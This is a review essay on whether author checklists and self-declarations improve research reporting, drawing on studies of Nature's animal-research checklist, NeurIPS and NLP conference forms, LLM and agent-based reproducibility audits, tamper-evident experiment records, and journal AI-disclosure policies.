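These gains are much larger than any at *PLOS ONE*, but the result still fell far short of the original goal. The study's plan, *Protocol for a retrospective, controlled cohort study* (Cramond, Irvine and colleagues, 2016), defined success as 80% of papers reporting all four details. Before looking at the data, the researchers replaced this target with a test for any change. They point out that 80% was very demanding, since authors would have to report each detail about 94% of the time, and that only one of 1,073 papers from leading British institutions in 2009 and 2010 had reported all four.

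A smaller study found the same pattern. Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017), in *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, compared *Nature* with *Cell*, a similarly prestigious journal that had no such checklist, using 20 animal studies from each journal in 2013 and another 20 from each in 2015. In *Nature*, the share of papers that addressed randomisation rose from 15% to 85%, blinding from 35% to 100%, and sample size from 5% to 75%. In *Cell*, blinding rose from 5% to 30%, randomisation fell from 5% to zero, and no paper in either year explained its sample size. With 20 papers in each group, a single paper changes a percentage by five points, but the gains in *Nature* are too large for that to matter much.

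### Why the results differ

Editorial enforcement is the most obvious explanation. Kousta and colleagues call monitoring compliance "resource-intensive, and sometimes frustrating" but "absolutely necessary" to the policy's success. They worked for the publisher, so they were assessing their own policy. The NPQIP group never saw the completed checklists, so it could not tell how strictly the editors enforced them. More than four in five of the later papers still lacked at least one key detail. Either editors let omissions through, or they accepted descriptions that the assessors judged inadequate.

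Evidence from another rule supports the enforcement explanation. Journals increasingly want authors to give identification codes for materials such as antibodies, so that others can obtain the same ones. In *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, Menke, Roelandse and colleagues (2020) report that authors did not routinely comply when journals relied on instructions or checklists, but did when editors asked them directly. Using software to read published papers, they found that between 2014 and 2019 the share of antibodies that readers could identify rose from 27% to 90% at *eLife*, which enforces the codes, and from 23% to 32% at *PLOS ONE*. Several members of the team are affiliated with SciCrunch, the company behind the software. This study was not randomised either, but a general trend would not easily explain the difference between the two journals.

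Timing may also have helped the Nature journals. According to the NPQIP group, authors completed the checklist when they revised their papers. Adding the details then took less extra work because they were already rewriting, and they had more to lose by ignoring the request because an editor had shown interest. *PLOS ONE* sent its request soon after submission, when authors thought the manuscript was finished.

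But the *PLOS ONE* authors also had a chance to fix their papers. Among the 655 accepted papers for which Hair and colleagues had complete timing data, the journal accepted only seven without a revision. These authors lacked an editor who pointed out the omissions. It is also unclear how late *Nature* requested the checklist. Han and colleagues, who confirmed the procedure with the journal's editors, write that authors had to supply it before peer review and update it with each revision. If this was the practice for the 2015 papers, a late request cannot explain the gains in their study.

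The forms also differed. The Nature checklist had ten items, several of them about experimental design, while ARRIVE includes the same questions among dozens of others. Nature authors also had to state whether they had taken each measure. *PLOS ONE* authors had to give a page number, so someone who had not blinded an experiment could cite the methods section without saying so. These differences could explain much of the contrast, but no one has tested this by giving authors the short form without checking it. Percie du Sert and colleagues evidently think that length matters, since they created the Essential 10 partly to give editors a list short enough to verify.

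Cell experiments in the Nature journals are a useful comparison with animal experiments because the authors, editors and checklist were largely the same. The share of cell experiment papers addressing each measure started close to zero and reached only 18% for randomisation, 23% for blinding and 34% for sample size, far below the levels for animal experiments. A short form with direct questions was therefore not enough. Han and colleagues list *Nature*'s requirements on randomisation and blinding as applying "at a minimum for all animal experiments", so editors may have insisted less for cell experiments. Authors may also have considered the measures irrelevant to cells.

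Authors who publish in *Nature* are not typical, and may have more staff to help with paperwork and more to lose from annoying an editor. Their F in the deterrence condition is larger, so even a modest chance of a check should affect them more. Comparing the same journals before and after the change removes fixed differences between their authors and others, but not differences in how readily they respond to a demand. The matched papers don't show whether *Nature* authors respond more readily than authors at similar journals, because they came from 198 journals, many of them much less selective. The NPQIP group warns that its study cannot show an improvement relative to similar journals. The comparison with *Cell* partly addresses this.

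Finally, the Nature journals introduced the checklist for everyone at once, so anything else that changed around May 2013 could have contributed. Editors and reviewers were probably paying more attention to reporting in general. Menke and colleagues found that *Nature*'s average score for rigour was already rising before the checklist, though it rose faster afterwards. The publisher also employed the person who selected the Nature-group papers and had a representative on the committee that managed the study, but the researchers kept control of the analysis and published it elsewhere. None of this seems enough to explain why the reporting of blinding rose from 6% to 63% in the Nature-group papers but only from 2% to 5% in the matched papers.

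The policy as a whole therefore probably caused most of the improvement, but we cannot tell how much came from the form, its timing or the editors' enforcement. The case for enforcement is strongest, because randomised evidence from the specialist's check at *BMJ Open* also supports it. Percie du Sert and colleagues likewise attribute the failure at *PLOS ONE* mainly to the lack of verification. They declare that four of them had been involved in the IICARus trial, which gave them first-hand knowledge of it but also a stake in how others interpret it.

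Enforcing the checklist at *PLOS ONE* would take more than 7,000 hours a year at the *BMJ Open* specialist's pace. That estimate covers only the 5,000 or so animal papers the journal publishes, not the manuscripts it rejects.

### Whether the experiments improved

Much of the improvement at the Nature journals came from papers disclosing what researchers had not done. Of the 115 later papers on animal experiments that addressed blinding, 42 reported that the researchers had used it, and the other 73 only commented on it, typically to say that they had not. Sample size calculations were described in 27 papers, while another 90 mentioned sample size without describing a calculation. Han and colleagues found much the same in *Nature*, where about half of the papers that addressed randomisation or blinding said that the researchers had not done it.

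These admissions let readers discount a result when nobody was blinded, instead of having to guess whether anyone was. They also suggest that many authors answered honestly, as Han and colleagues argue, since few people would invent a weakness in their own study. But they don't show that the authors who said they used blinding were telling the truth.

The share of papers that reported actually taking a measure also rose. Blinding went from 4% to 22.8% and sample-size calculations from 2% to 14.8%. The share describing how researchers randomised the animals rose from 1.8% to 11.2%, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Some laboratories may have improved their experiments, while others may always have blinded their assessors without reporting it. The journals received the later papers within 18 months of the new policy, and many of the experiments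 must have been under way or finished when authors completed the form. Much of the rise is therefore more likely to reflect better reporting of existing practice.

Authors could still act on a few items at a late stage. The share of Nature-group papers reporting a recent test of cell lines for mycoplasma, a common bacterial contaminant, rose from 1% to 26%, while it stayed at 1% in the matched papers. A laboratory that still has the cells can run this test during revision, but it cannot blind a finished experiment. Some of the increase could therefore be a change in conduct, although readers can't tell from the papers when the tests took place.

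A 2017 survey by the publisher suggests that the checklist has some effect on authors' later work. About a quarter of the Nature authors who responded said that they used it to a large extent outside the publishing process. But they were reporting their own behavior to a publisher with an interest in the answer, and using a checklist in the laboratory can mean anything from designing experiments around it to simply having a copy there. Kousta and colleagues cite the survey as evidence of an impact on laboratory practice, but they describe the effect on experimental design as "far more modest" than the effect on reporting.

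Finding out whether more researchers blinded their assessors would require examining laboratory notebooks or allocation records from before and after the policy. Neither the NPQIP group nor Han and colleagues did this, and the Nature editors monitored compliance without those records.

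## Author checklists at machine-learning conferences and audits of the answers

Most machine-learning experiments consist of running code, so anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can repeat them. This should make self-attestations easier to audit than in fields such as animal research. For several years, however, the large conferences collected thousands of self-attestations and left the checking to reviewers, who seldom had time to run the code.

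### The NeurIPS checklist and its first year

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, requires authors to append a checklist to their paper. They answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. The 2024 version had 15 questions on topics such as limitations, code and data, computing resources, societal impact and ethics approval. One was whether the paper reports error bars, which show how much a result varies, such as from one run to the next.

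*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, reprints the current checklist instructions. Reviewers see the answers and are supposed to weigh them, and the final checklist appears with the published paper. The organisers desk-reject any paper without a checklist, but that penalty does not cover false answers.

The conference also affects the penalty for an honest answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the guidelines for that year. In them, the organisers warned authors that reviewers would look unfavourably on a "no" to the question about reproducing the experiments, but promised to tell reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. In the deterrence condition, the warning raises the disclosure cost d and the promise lowers it.

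NeurIPS first required a checklist at submission in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the checklist as one of three measures. The organisers also announced that they expected authors to release code for accepted papers, but did not require it, and they invited volunteers to try to reproduce those papers. Authors completed the checklist when they submitted in May and again with the final version in October.

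About 40% of submissions came with code, according to their authors, and 74.4% of accepted papers had it in the final version. The year before, under 50% did. This rise cannot be attributed to the checklist, because the code policy was introduced at the same time. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also encouraged authors to share code in 2019 but had no checklist, and the share of its papers with code rose from 36% at submission to 67% in final versions.

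NeurIPS reviewers checked one checklist answer, whether the authors had provided code. At least one reviewer confirmed it for 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said yes. Some of the other authors may have answered falsely, but reviewers can overlook a link, and an author who planned to release the code later might have ticked "yes" in good faith. Code is among the easiest items to check, and we don't know how accurate the other answers were.

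For 36% of submissions, authors said that error bars were not applicable, though for 87% they said that they clearly defined the statistics they used to report results. Only 9% of submissions had theory as their main subject. The "not applicable" answer therefore looks evasive, and authors who had run an experiment only once may have chosen it to avoid saying "no".

Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a submission. When reviewers reported that code was available, they looked at it less than half the time (2,255 of 5,298). Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about one in eight of those accepted, but they started after the final versions were due, so a bad result could not lead to a paper's rejection. The reproducibility challenge has since grown, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces it as an official conference track.

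Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved papers or research. But their claim about medicine, that CONSORT improved reporting on 22 checklist items, overstates the Cochrane review they cite.

### What 10,405 forms show

Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, adopted a similar checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to say whether their paper contained details such as the number of parameters in each model, but they did not have to include those details. Reviewers saw the answers, but the public did not.

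For ten items, the researchers could compare these answers with 50 papers from a 2018 conference that an earlier team had checked by hand. Eight of the ten appeared more often after the checklist was introduced. But the later figures rely on authors' descriptions of their own papers. If authors overclaimed on every item as much as the NeurIPS figures for code suggest, a true rate of 50% would look like 70%. The earlier percentages are also uncertain by up to 14 points either way, because they come from only 50 papers. The checklist answers then barely changed from one conference to the next, and Magnusson and colleagues conclude that reporting had stagnated after an initial rise.

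Submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but a thorough researcher will probably write a better paper and also have more to tick, so this does not show that the form helped. The 664 submissions with "yes" for every answer had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below the average at each conference. If reviewers had been rewarding the answers themselves, these papers should have done best. The researchers suspect that some authors ticked every box to get past the form. At the one conference that allowed blank answers, papers with an entirely blank form had an acceptance rate 24 percentage points below average.

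Reviewers therefore seem to have judged the papers and largely ignored the forms, so authors had little to gain from a false "yes" or to lose from an honest "no". Many authors did answer "no". They reported giving no link to their data in a quarter of all submissions, and not describing how they collected new data in 14% (650) of the submissions that had any. The penalty for leaving the information out was also limited, since reviewers still accepted 28.9% of papers that provided neither the new data nor a description of how it was collected, compared with 39.4% overall.

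Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the answers so that readers could hold authors to them, and the main NLP conference planned to do so from 2023. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examines 3,124 public forms from a large NLP conference in 2025, which also required authors to answer questions on ethics and AI use. Authors complied more with the reproducibility questions than with those on ethics and social impact. Over half disregarded the question about the risks of their work, so publication alone evidently did not make authors take it seriously.

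### Reporting before and after the checklists

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to look for seven kinds of information in 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They checked the method against papers that people had labelled. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. They conclude that the improvement began before the checklists and reflects a wider movement towards open science.

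The table shows the average yearly change, in percentage points, for three of the seven items at the four conferences that adopted a checklist. "Data splits" means authors stated which data they used for training and which they held back for testing.

| Conference and year of checklist | Code, before → after | Hardware, before → after | Data splits, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2019 | 5.0 → 4.9 | 0.8 → 11.7 | 0.3 → 2.1 |
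| AAAI, 2021 | 4.5 → 4.4 | 1.1 → 1.9 | 5.1 → −3.2 |
| IJCAI, 2021 | 4.8 → 5.2 | −0.3 → 1.2 | 3.9 → −2.2 |
| ICML, 2023 | 5.7 → 1.4 | 1.6 → 7.4 | −0.2 → −0.6 |

The trend in code sharing supports their conclusion. Authors at NeurIPS, AAAI and IJCAI were already sharing more code each year and continued to do so at about the same pace. The trend in hardware reporting fits less well. The share of NeurIPS papers that described the computers used had hardly changed for years, then rose by almost 12 percentage points a year. An author can add this detail in one sentence after the experiment is over, without admitting to any weakness. The same is true of animal husbandry details in the *PLOS ONE* trial.

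The checklist is a plausible but unproven cause of that rise. AAAI and IJCAI also had checklists, and hardware reporting there rose only slightly faster than before. Authors who train large models, for whom hardware matters more, may have favoured NeurIPS and ICML. Coakley and colleagues could not control for authors choosing conferences partly by their requirements. The ICML trend after the checklist is also based on only two years of data.

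They also estimate, without rerunning the papers, that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They multiplied the share of papers that provide code and data by success rates from an earlier study, in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers with both and five of 15 with data only. The estimated increase therefore essentially reflects the rise in code sharing.

### An LLM that compares answers with papers

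Reviewers are short of time, so Goldberg and colleagues tested whether an LLM could check the content of checklist answers. Before the 2024 NeurIPS deadline, authors could volunteer to upload their paper and completed checklist. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4 received the author's answer and justification and the text of the paper. It then produced written feedback and a rating of "no significant concerns" or "needs improvement". Only the authors saw the results.

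Participants made 234 submissions, covering 184 different papers. In a voluntary survey afterwards, 70% of the 63 respondents found the feedback useful, and the same share said they would change their paper or their checklist answers. Participants had been more enthusiastic before they tried the tool. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 reported inaccurate feedback, often because it asked for something the paper already contained, and 14 reported feedback that was too strict.

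The ratings support the complaint about strictness. Every submission received "needs improvement" on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half received it on 12 or more. An editor could not have used these ratings to identify careless authors. The tool also ignored figures and external links, and its rating could change even when the author had not changed the answer or the justification.

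Thirty-five survey responses described changes that authors planned to make after getting the tool's feedback. Fourteen were about writing better justifications on the checklist, and only six were about adding details of experiments, data or computing to the paper. Authors ran forty papers through the tool twice, and when they revised a justification, they more than doubled its length over half the time. Some of these revisions must have made the forms more accurate, and two respondents said they would correct a wrong answer. But the tool assessed the form as well as the paper, and authors can improve the form much more quickly.

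Goldberg and colleagues tested this weakness and found that rewriting the justifications improved the ratings even when the papers stayed the same. They built the tool to help authors, and they warn against using such a system to police authors without human oversight. Newer models would probably read papers more accurately than GPT-4 did, but even a perfect reading of the manuscript would not show whether the error bars came from real runs.

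### Running the code at STAI-X 2026

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of all 36 papers accepted at STAI-X 2026. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, tried to run the authors' code. The conference would not publish a paper in its proceedings until its authors had resolved any problem found.

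Authors first completed a form more specific than the one at NeurIPS. For every table and figure with experimental results, they listed the script that produces it, the command that runs the script, the expected output and the running time. They also stated how closely a new run should match the paper, and whether an outsider could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all.

Dong and colleagues explain the procedure with an invented case to protect the authors' anonymity. In it, a paper reports a root mean squared error of 0.80 for Model A and 0.60 for Model B. This metric measures how far predictions fall from the true values, and is the square root of the average squared error. The author declares that a certain script reproduces the table to within 0.001.

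1. The agent runs the script. It works but prints 0.64 and 0.36.
2. The agent drafts a request that sets these numbers beside the paper and the author's declaration. A human reviewer approves it, and it goes to the author.
3. The author finds that the script left out the last step and printed the mean squared error under the wrong heading. She adds the square root.
4. The agent runs the new version, which prints 0.80 and 0.60, since 0.80² = 0.64 and 0.60² = 0.36. It recommends closing the case, and a human reviewer agrees.

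The paper in this example was correct, but the code had an error. No reader could have found it by comparing the manuscript with the checklist, because the two were consistent.

The real audit covered 133 tables and figures. A checking agent had up to 30 minutes for each, and a second agent reviewed its findings and decided whether the authors needed to act. Human reviewers compared the figures by eye and approved all 20 requests sent to authors, which concerned ten of the 36 papers. Fourteen requests were about missing code, including nine for a single paper. The rest concerned code that crashed, missing data, or a mismatch between the code and the paper.

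All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their manuscripts. The team with nine requests acknowledged that several scripts it had listed as available were missing, then supplied them and corrected the form. The audit exposed a false attestation, but this was most likely an oversight, since the team had named the missing files.

The conference closed all 20 cases before publication, some without reproducing the result. In nine, the agent ran the corrected code successfully. In six, it confirmed only that the missing code was now present, because running everything would have taken too long or needed unavailable data. Reviewers closed the other five on their own judgement or after further explanations. In one of these, they accepted a chart of running times redrawn from the authors' own measurements, without repeating them. In another, the agent had reported a calculation as missing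 when it was elsewhere in the code.

Most of the 133 results never reached that stage. The agent got no new output for 85 of them, and for 68 of those it judged that the authors didn't need to respond. About half the results therefore passed without a successful run or a question to the authors. This was often reasonable, since a model that takes days to train won't finish in 30 minutes. But "all issues closed" means only that the authors dealt with the problems the audit found, and the results may still be unconfirmed.

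Authors had strong reasons to cooperate. Their papers were already accepted, so they stood to lose a publication (a large F in the deterrence condition), and the repair often only required uploading a file (a small c). Every paper had both a form and an audit, so the deployment cannot show what either would have achieved alone.

### Did the declarations inform the agent or disarm it?

Dong and colleagues also tested what the checklist contributed. They repeated the first stage of the audit on the ten papers that had received requests, which had 39 results in total, three times with the authors' completed checklists and three times with blank ones.

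The agent concluded that authors needed to act in 68 of 117 assessments (58.1%) with completed checklists and in 84 of 117 (71.8%) with blank ones. The gap appeared in all three repeats. Completed checklists led to fewer such judgements for 13 of the 39 results, more for three and the same number for 23. If completing the checklist made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to three would occur about 2% of the time. That calculation treats the results as independent, but they are not, because they come from only ten papers. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

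Part of the drop also follows from the agent's instructions, which were to consider whether an author's declaration explained a problem before asking for a repair. An author who had declared that she could share data from only one city would not be asked for the rest.

The drop in requests is an improvement only if the missing requests were unnecessary. Declarations may have supplied context that spared authors pointless questions, or they may have been accepted as excuses for real faults. The audit records contain examples of both, and of a third effect that worked against the authors.

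The form for one paper listed a runtime of six to ten hours for the main computation and a separate command for the analysis that followed. This led the agent to skip the computation and try the shorter analysis, which it had time to check. It found that the analysis script was missing.

In another case, the authors declared that a table should be assembled from saved results. With the completed form, the agent did this in all three repeats and checked nothing else, but with a blank form, it once traced the numbers back to the code that generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper. The declaration was accurate, but it led the agent to miss this discrepancy by directing it to the saved results.

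In the third case, the authors had promised a script for calculating the values in a figure but hadn't provided it. The agent requested the script in every audit where it had the form. Without the form, it noticed the script was missing in one audit but treated it as optional. Here the attestation worked by giving the agent a specific claim to test.

Three anecdotes cannot show which effect dominates. To find out, experts with ample time could check each of the 39 results for real faults without seeing the checklists or the agent's verdicts. Their findings would show whether the requests that disappeared were mostly about harmless limitations, in which case the declarations supplied context, or about real faults, in which case they supplied excuses. A stronger test would be to plant known faults in working code, give the agent an accurate, blank or misleading declaration at random, and count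 the faults it missed and its false alarms. Goldberg and colleagues used planted errors on a small scale when tuning their assistant.

Such a test should also include papers that passed. The experiment used only the ten papers in which the agent had raised a problem despite having the completed form. If declarations led the agent to dismiss every real fault in a paper, that paper would be among the 26 that nobody audited again, so the comparison may miss the worst cases.

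Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from a single conference and that the agent was not fully consistent. With the same papers and completed forms, it flagged 22, 25 and 21 results for action in the three repeats. They also did not measure how much time authors and reviewers spent on the audit. The agent took a median of 40 minutes per paper to repeat an audit with a completed form, less than half the time that the specialist at *BMJ Open* needed for a content check. At that pace, auditing the roughly 12,000 papers that the five leading AI conferences published in 2024 would take about 8,000 hours of agent time. That may well be feasible, but the human approval that corrected the agent's mistakes at STAI-X would be harder to supply.

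### Reproduction by volunteers at ICML 2026

Outsiders can also audit papers without any declaration from the authors. In the summer of 2026, the AI company Hugging Face and the research platform AlphaXiv invited people to use their own coding agents on papers accepted by ICML, aiming to test the main claims of every paper, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*. Participants published a log of each attempt, and an automated judge assessed it. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) lists prizes including one for the best falsification or negative result. Dong and colleagues report that an agent checked code the same year at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems, and that authors responded with repairs.

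The ICML volunteers checked far more papers than any conference audit. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 of them. In 23%, it found at least one claim false or contested. Participants had extracted about 16 claims per paper, so a single verified or contested claim is weak evidence about a paper as a whole.

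Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single failed reproduction is weak evidence against an author. Missing materials and small-scale tests also limited what the volunteers could establish. Dong and colleagues mention a case in which the organisers withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. That mistake would have been less likely if the author had declared the units, the command and the expected output. Such errors matter more once a conference imposes penalties, because punishing honest authors by mistake weakens the deterrent.

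### Tamper-evident records of experiments

Even a successful rerun shows only that the code can produce the published numbers. The researchers may have obtained them some other way, or chosen the best of 50 runs. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) point out that someone who invented a table of results can tick "yes" on every line of a checklist. They want conferences to require a record of the original computation that the researchers cannot alter afterwards.

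They built a tool, K-Veritas, to show that this is feasible. The author adds a short prefix to the command that starts the experiment. While the experiment runs, the tool records the code, its printed output, and the activity of the processor, memory and graphics card. At the end it condenses the record into a digest, a 64-character string that would be different if even one character of the record changed. It sends only the digest, not the data, to an outside service, which signs it with a secret key that the author never holds. Anyone can then use a public key to check whether the record is the one the service signed.

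Keita and Homan state the guarantee as a bound. If R is the record that the tool made and R* a different one that an attacker tries to pass off with a signature σ*, then

Pr[R* passes verification with σ* and R* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

where ε_sig is the probability of forging a signature and ε_hash that of finding two records with the same digest. Both are practically zero. The bound covers changes to the record after the run, so an author could no longer improve a number with a text editor. It doesn't cover what happened during the run. An author could write a program that keeps the graphics card busy and prints numbers chosen in advance, and the service would sign the record. Someone who controls the operating system could feed the tool false readings.

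Keita and Homan list these attacks themselves and argue that the scheme would still make fabrication harder. It would help less with selective reporting. The tool registers every run made under it, including failures, but an author can experiment without the tool and then switch it on for the version that worked. An experiment can also be badly designed even if its record is authentic. Whoever runs the signing service would have considerable power over what counts as a legitimate result, so Keita and Homan propose an independent non-profit and, eventually, several competing services.

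The tool's developers suggest that conferences begin with a voluntary badge, then expect the records, and within three to eight years desk-reject or scrutinise papers that lack them. The developers have an interest in the tool's adoption, and they offer no evidence yet that it changes what researchers do. Their case for making it compulsory rests partly on a 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four leading security conferences. Only 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and 44% of those materials ran. Neither availability nor function improved significantly when the conferences set up committees to check materials that authors submitted voluntarily.

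## Journal rules on declaring AI use

Most journals now ask authors whether a chatbot helped write their paper. They can't check the answer the way an auditor at a machine-learning conference can rerun an author's code, because any remaining evidence is in the author's chat history.

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors not to list AI as an author and to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 96 of 100 journals required disclosure. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found that only 35 of 65 computer-science conferences had a disclosure policy.

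Journals differ on where the statement goes. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration just before the references, according to its *Generative AI policies for journals* (updated June 2026). The declaration names the tool and its purpose, and confirms that the authors reviewed the output. Authors who used AI in the research itself describe that use in the methods section. The *American Journal of Political Science* asks for disclosure both in the manuscript's text or footnotes and in the questionnaire that authors complete at submission, according to its *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (2026).

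Many journals don't require authors to declare spelling and grammar checks, but they differ on which other uses of AI must be declared. Elsevier asks for a declaration when a tool makes substantive changes to sentence structure. Wiley asks for one when a tool substantially edits, develops or translates any part of a manuscript, according to *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an account of a panel of statistics editors. The *Journal of Science Communication*, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, instead counts translation as routine editing that needs no disclosure.

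### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, tested whether such rules affect how authors write. In January 2025 they collected the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields by citations. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. They found no policy for the other 1,529. They then estimated how much AI-assisted text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025.

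Their main method does not judge individual papers. It relies on the fact that LLMs use some adjectives far more often than people do, and treats a large group of abstracts as a mixture of human and machine writing. For any word,

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

where α is the AI share of the mixture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "pivotal" appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of machine-written ones. If it turns up in 3% of this month's abstracts, α is 20%, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. Other adjectives will suggest slightly different values, so the method picks the α that makes the whole set of observed words most probable, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate.

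The result depends on the two reference patterns staying fixed. If people pick up "pivotal" from reading machine-written text, α rises even if nobody has used AI. α falls if authors learn which words look suspicious and delete them. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) describes earlier research in which trends in the use of several such words changed abruptly in spring 2024, just after studies had publicised them as signs of LLM text.

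Gray's own estimate uses less notorious words and simpler arithmetic. The share of papers containing "additionally" grew by at most 9% a year up to 2022, then by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. He assumed that ordinary changes in style would produce no more than the fastest earlier growth, and counted the papers above that level. In 2024, about 730,000 more papers than expected, or 12% of the year's output, contained at least two of eight such words. For comparison, he did the same with papers containing at least two of "red", "blue" and "yellow", which LLMs are not expected to favour, and found no excess (−0.1%).

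He and Bu also repeated their analysis with a list of 110 words, with a method similar to Gray's, and with ZeroGPT, a commercial detector. The two word-based checks correlated closely with the main estimate (0.94 and 0.98), and ZeroGPT less closely (0.66). The checks are strong evidence that AI-assisted writing grew. They are weaker evidence of how common it was, because the first two count words, as the main estimate does, and any two series that climb after 2022 will correlate strongly.

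### Did the policies fail?

He and Bu found that AI-assisted text grew at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy, with no significant difference in any field or group of countries. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them (about 0.1%) included a statement that the authors had used AI in writing. They conclude that the policies have largely failed to promote transparency or restrain AI use.

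Most of these policies were never meant to reduce AI use. Among the journals that require disclosure, 96.8% allow AI for writing and editing, so rising use is not in itself a breach, and He and Bu accept that preventing it may not be the real objective. Comparing journals with and without policies still helps show whether the rules change what researchers do. If many authors had stopped using chatbots to avoid declaring it, AI use should have grown more slowly in journals with policies.

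But the study could easily have missed such an effect. He and Bu knew which journals had a policy in January 2025 but not when each one had adopted it. A journal that introduced its rule in December 2024 counts as having had one throughout, so its earlier papers are wrongly counted as written under a rule. Authors at a journal without its own policy may also be subject to a rule from its publisher or society. Both problems make journals with and without a policy look more alike than they are.

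Researchers could run a better test by comparing the same journals before and after they began requiring disclosure. When He and Bu collected the policies again in October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required it, and for most of these the date of the change is known to within nine months.

Even a better-dated study would have trouble measuring the outcome, since word frequencies cannot separate language polishing from drafting. If a policy led authors to stop generating whole paragraphs and use an LLM only to correct their English, their behavior would change considerably, but α might hardly move.

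The disclosures provide little evidence that journal policies work. He and Bu note that the disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, and suggest that policies may be encouraging some authors to be open, but the rise may only reflect growing use of AI. Two thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with policies, and about 70% of the journals had one. If those journals also published about 70% of the papers, their authors were no more likely to disclose than authors elsewhere. With only 76 cases, the true rate at journals with a policy could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.4 times the rate elsewhere, so policies may still have a modest benefit.

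The count of 76 is probably too low. He and Bu report disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but Elsevier has authors put theirs in a separate section, and a few journals collect the statement only through the submission system or a cover letter. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found statements in 51 of 2,046 articles (2.5%), about 25 times He and Bu's rate, though its sample was much smaller and covered only one field.

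He and Bu also calculate that in early 2025 there were 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported this as one in 40 suspected papers admitting AI use, but nobody matched suspected papers with disclosures. The ratio divides α, a share of text that must have been about 17%, by the 0.43% of papers with a disclosure statement. If AI wrote 17% of the abstracts in full and none of the rest, one user in 40 disclosed. If it wrote a sixth of every abstract, every author was a user and only about one in 230 disclosed.

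Exemptions for light editing explain some of the gap, because many of these authors owed no declaration. But exemptions would have to be very common to explain all of it. Even if nine in ten of the 40 papers were exempt, four would have owed a statement for every one that had it.

### When the submission form asks every author

A search of published papers can't show whether an author who didn't mention AI use ignored a question about it or was never asked. Some publishers ask everyone who submits a manuscript, and BMJ Group made the question compulsory in April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues counted the answers for 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals by that November. Authors disclosed AI use for 1,431 manuscripts (5.7%), and 87% of those authors said they had used it to improve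 their writing.

Since August 2023, the JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and a dozen other medical journals, has asked authors whether they used AI. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found disclosures in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts submitted up to May 2025. In a later count by the same team, the monthly rate had reached almost 6% by October 2025, according to MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026).

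Neither team had an independent measure of AI use. The published version of the BMJ study, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), compares its 5.7% disclosure rate with earlier survey estimates of 28% to 76%. Those surveys asked researchers about their use of AI in general. Someone who uses a chatbot every week may still submit a manuscript prepared without one, so the gap exaggerates the number of false answers.

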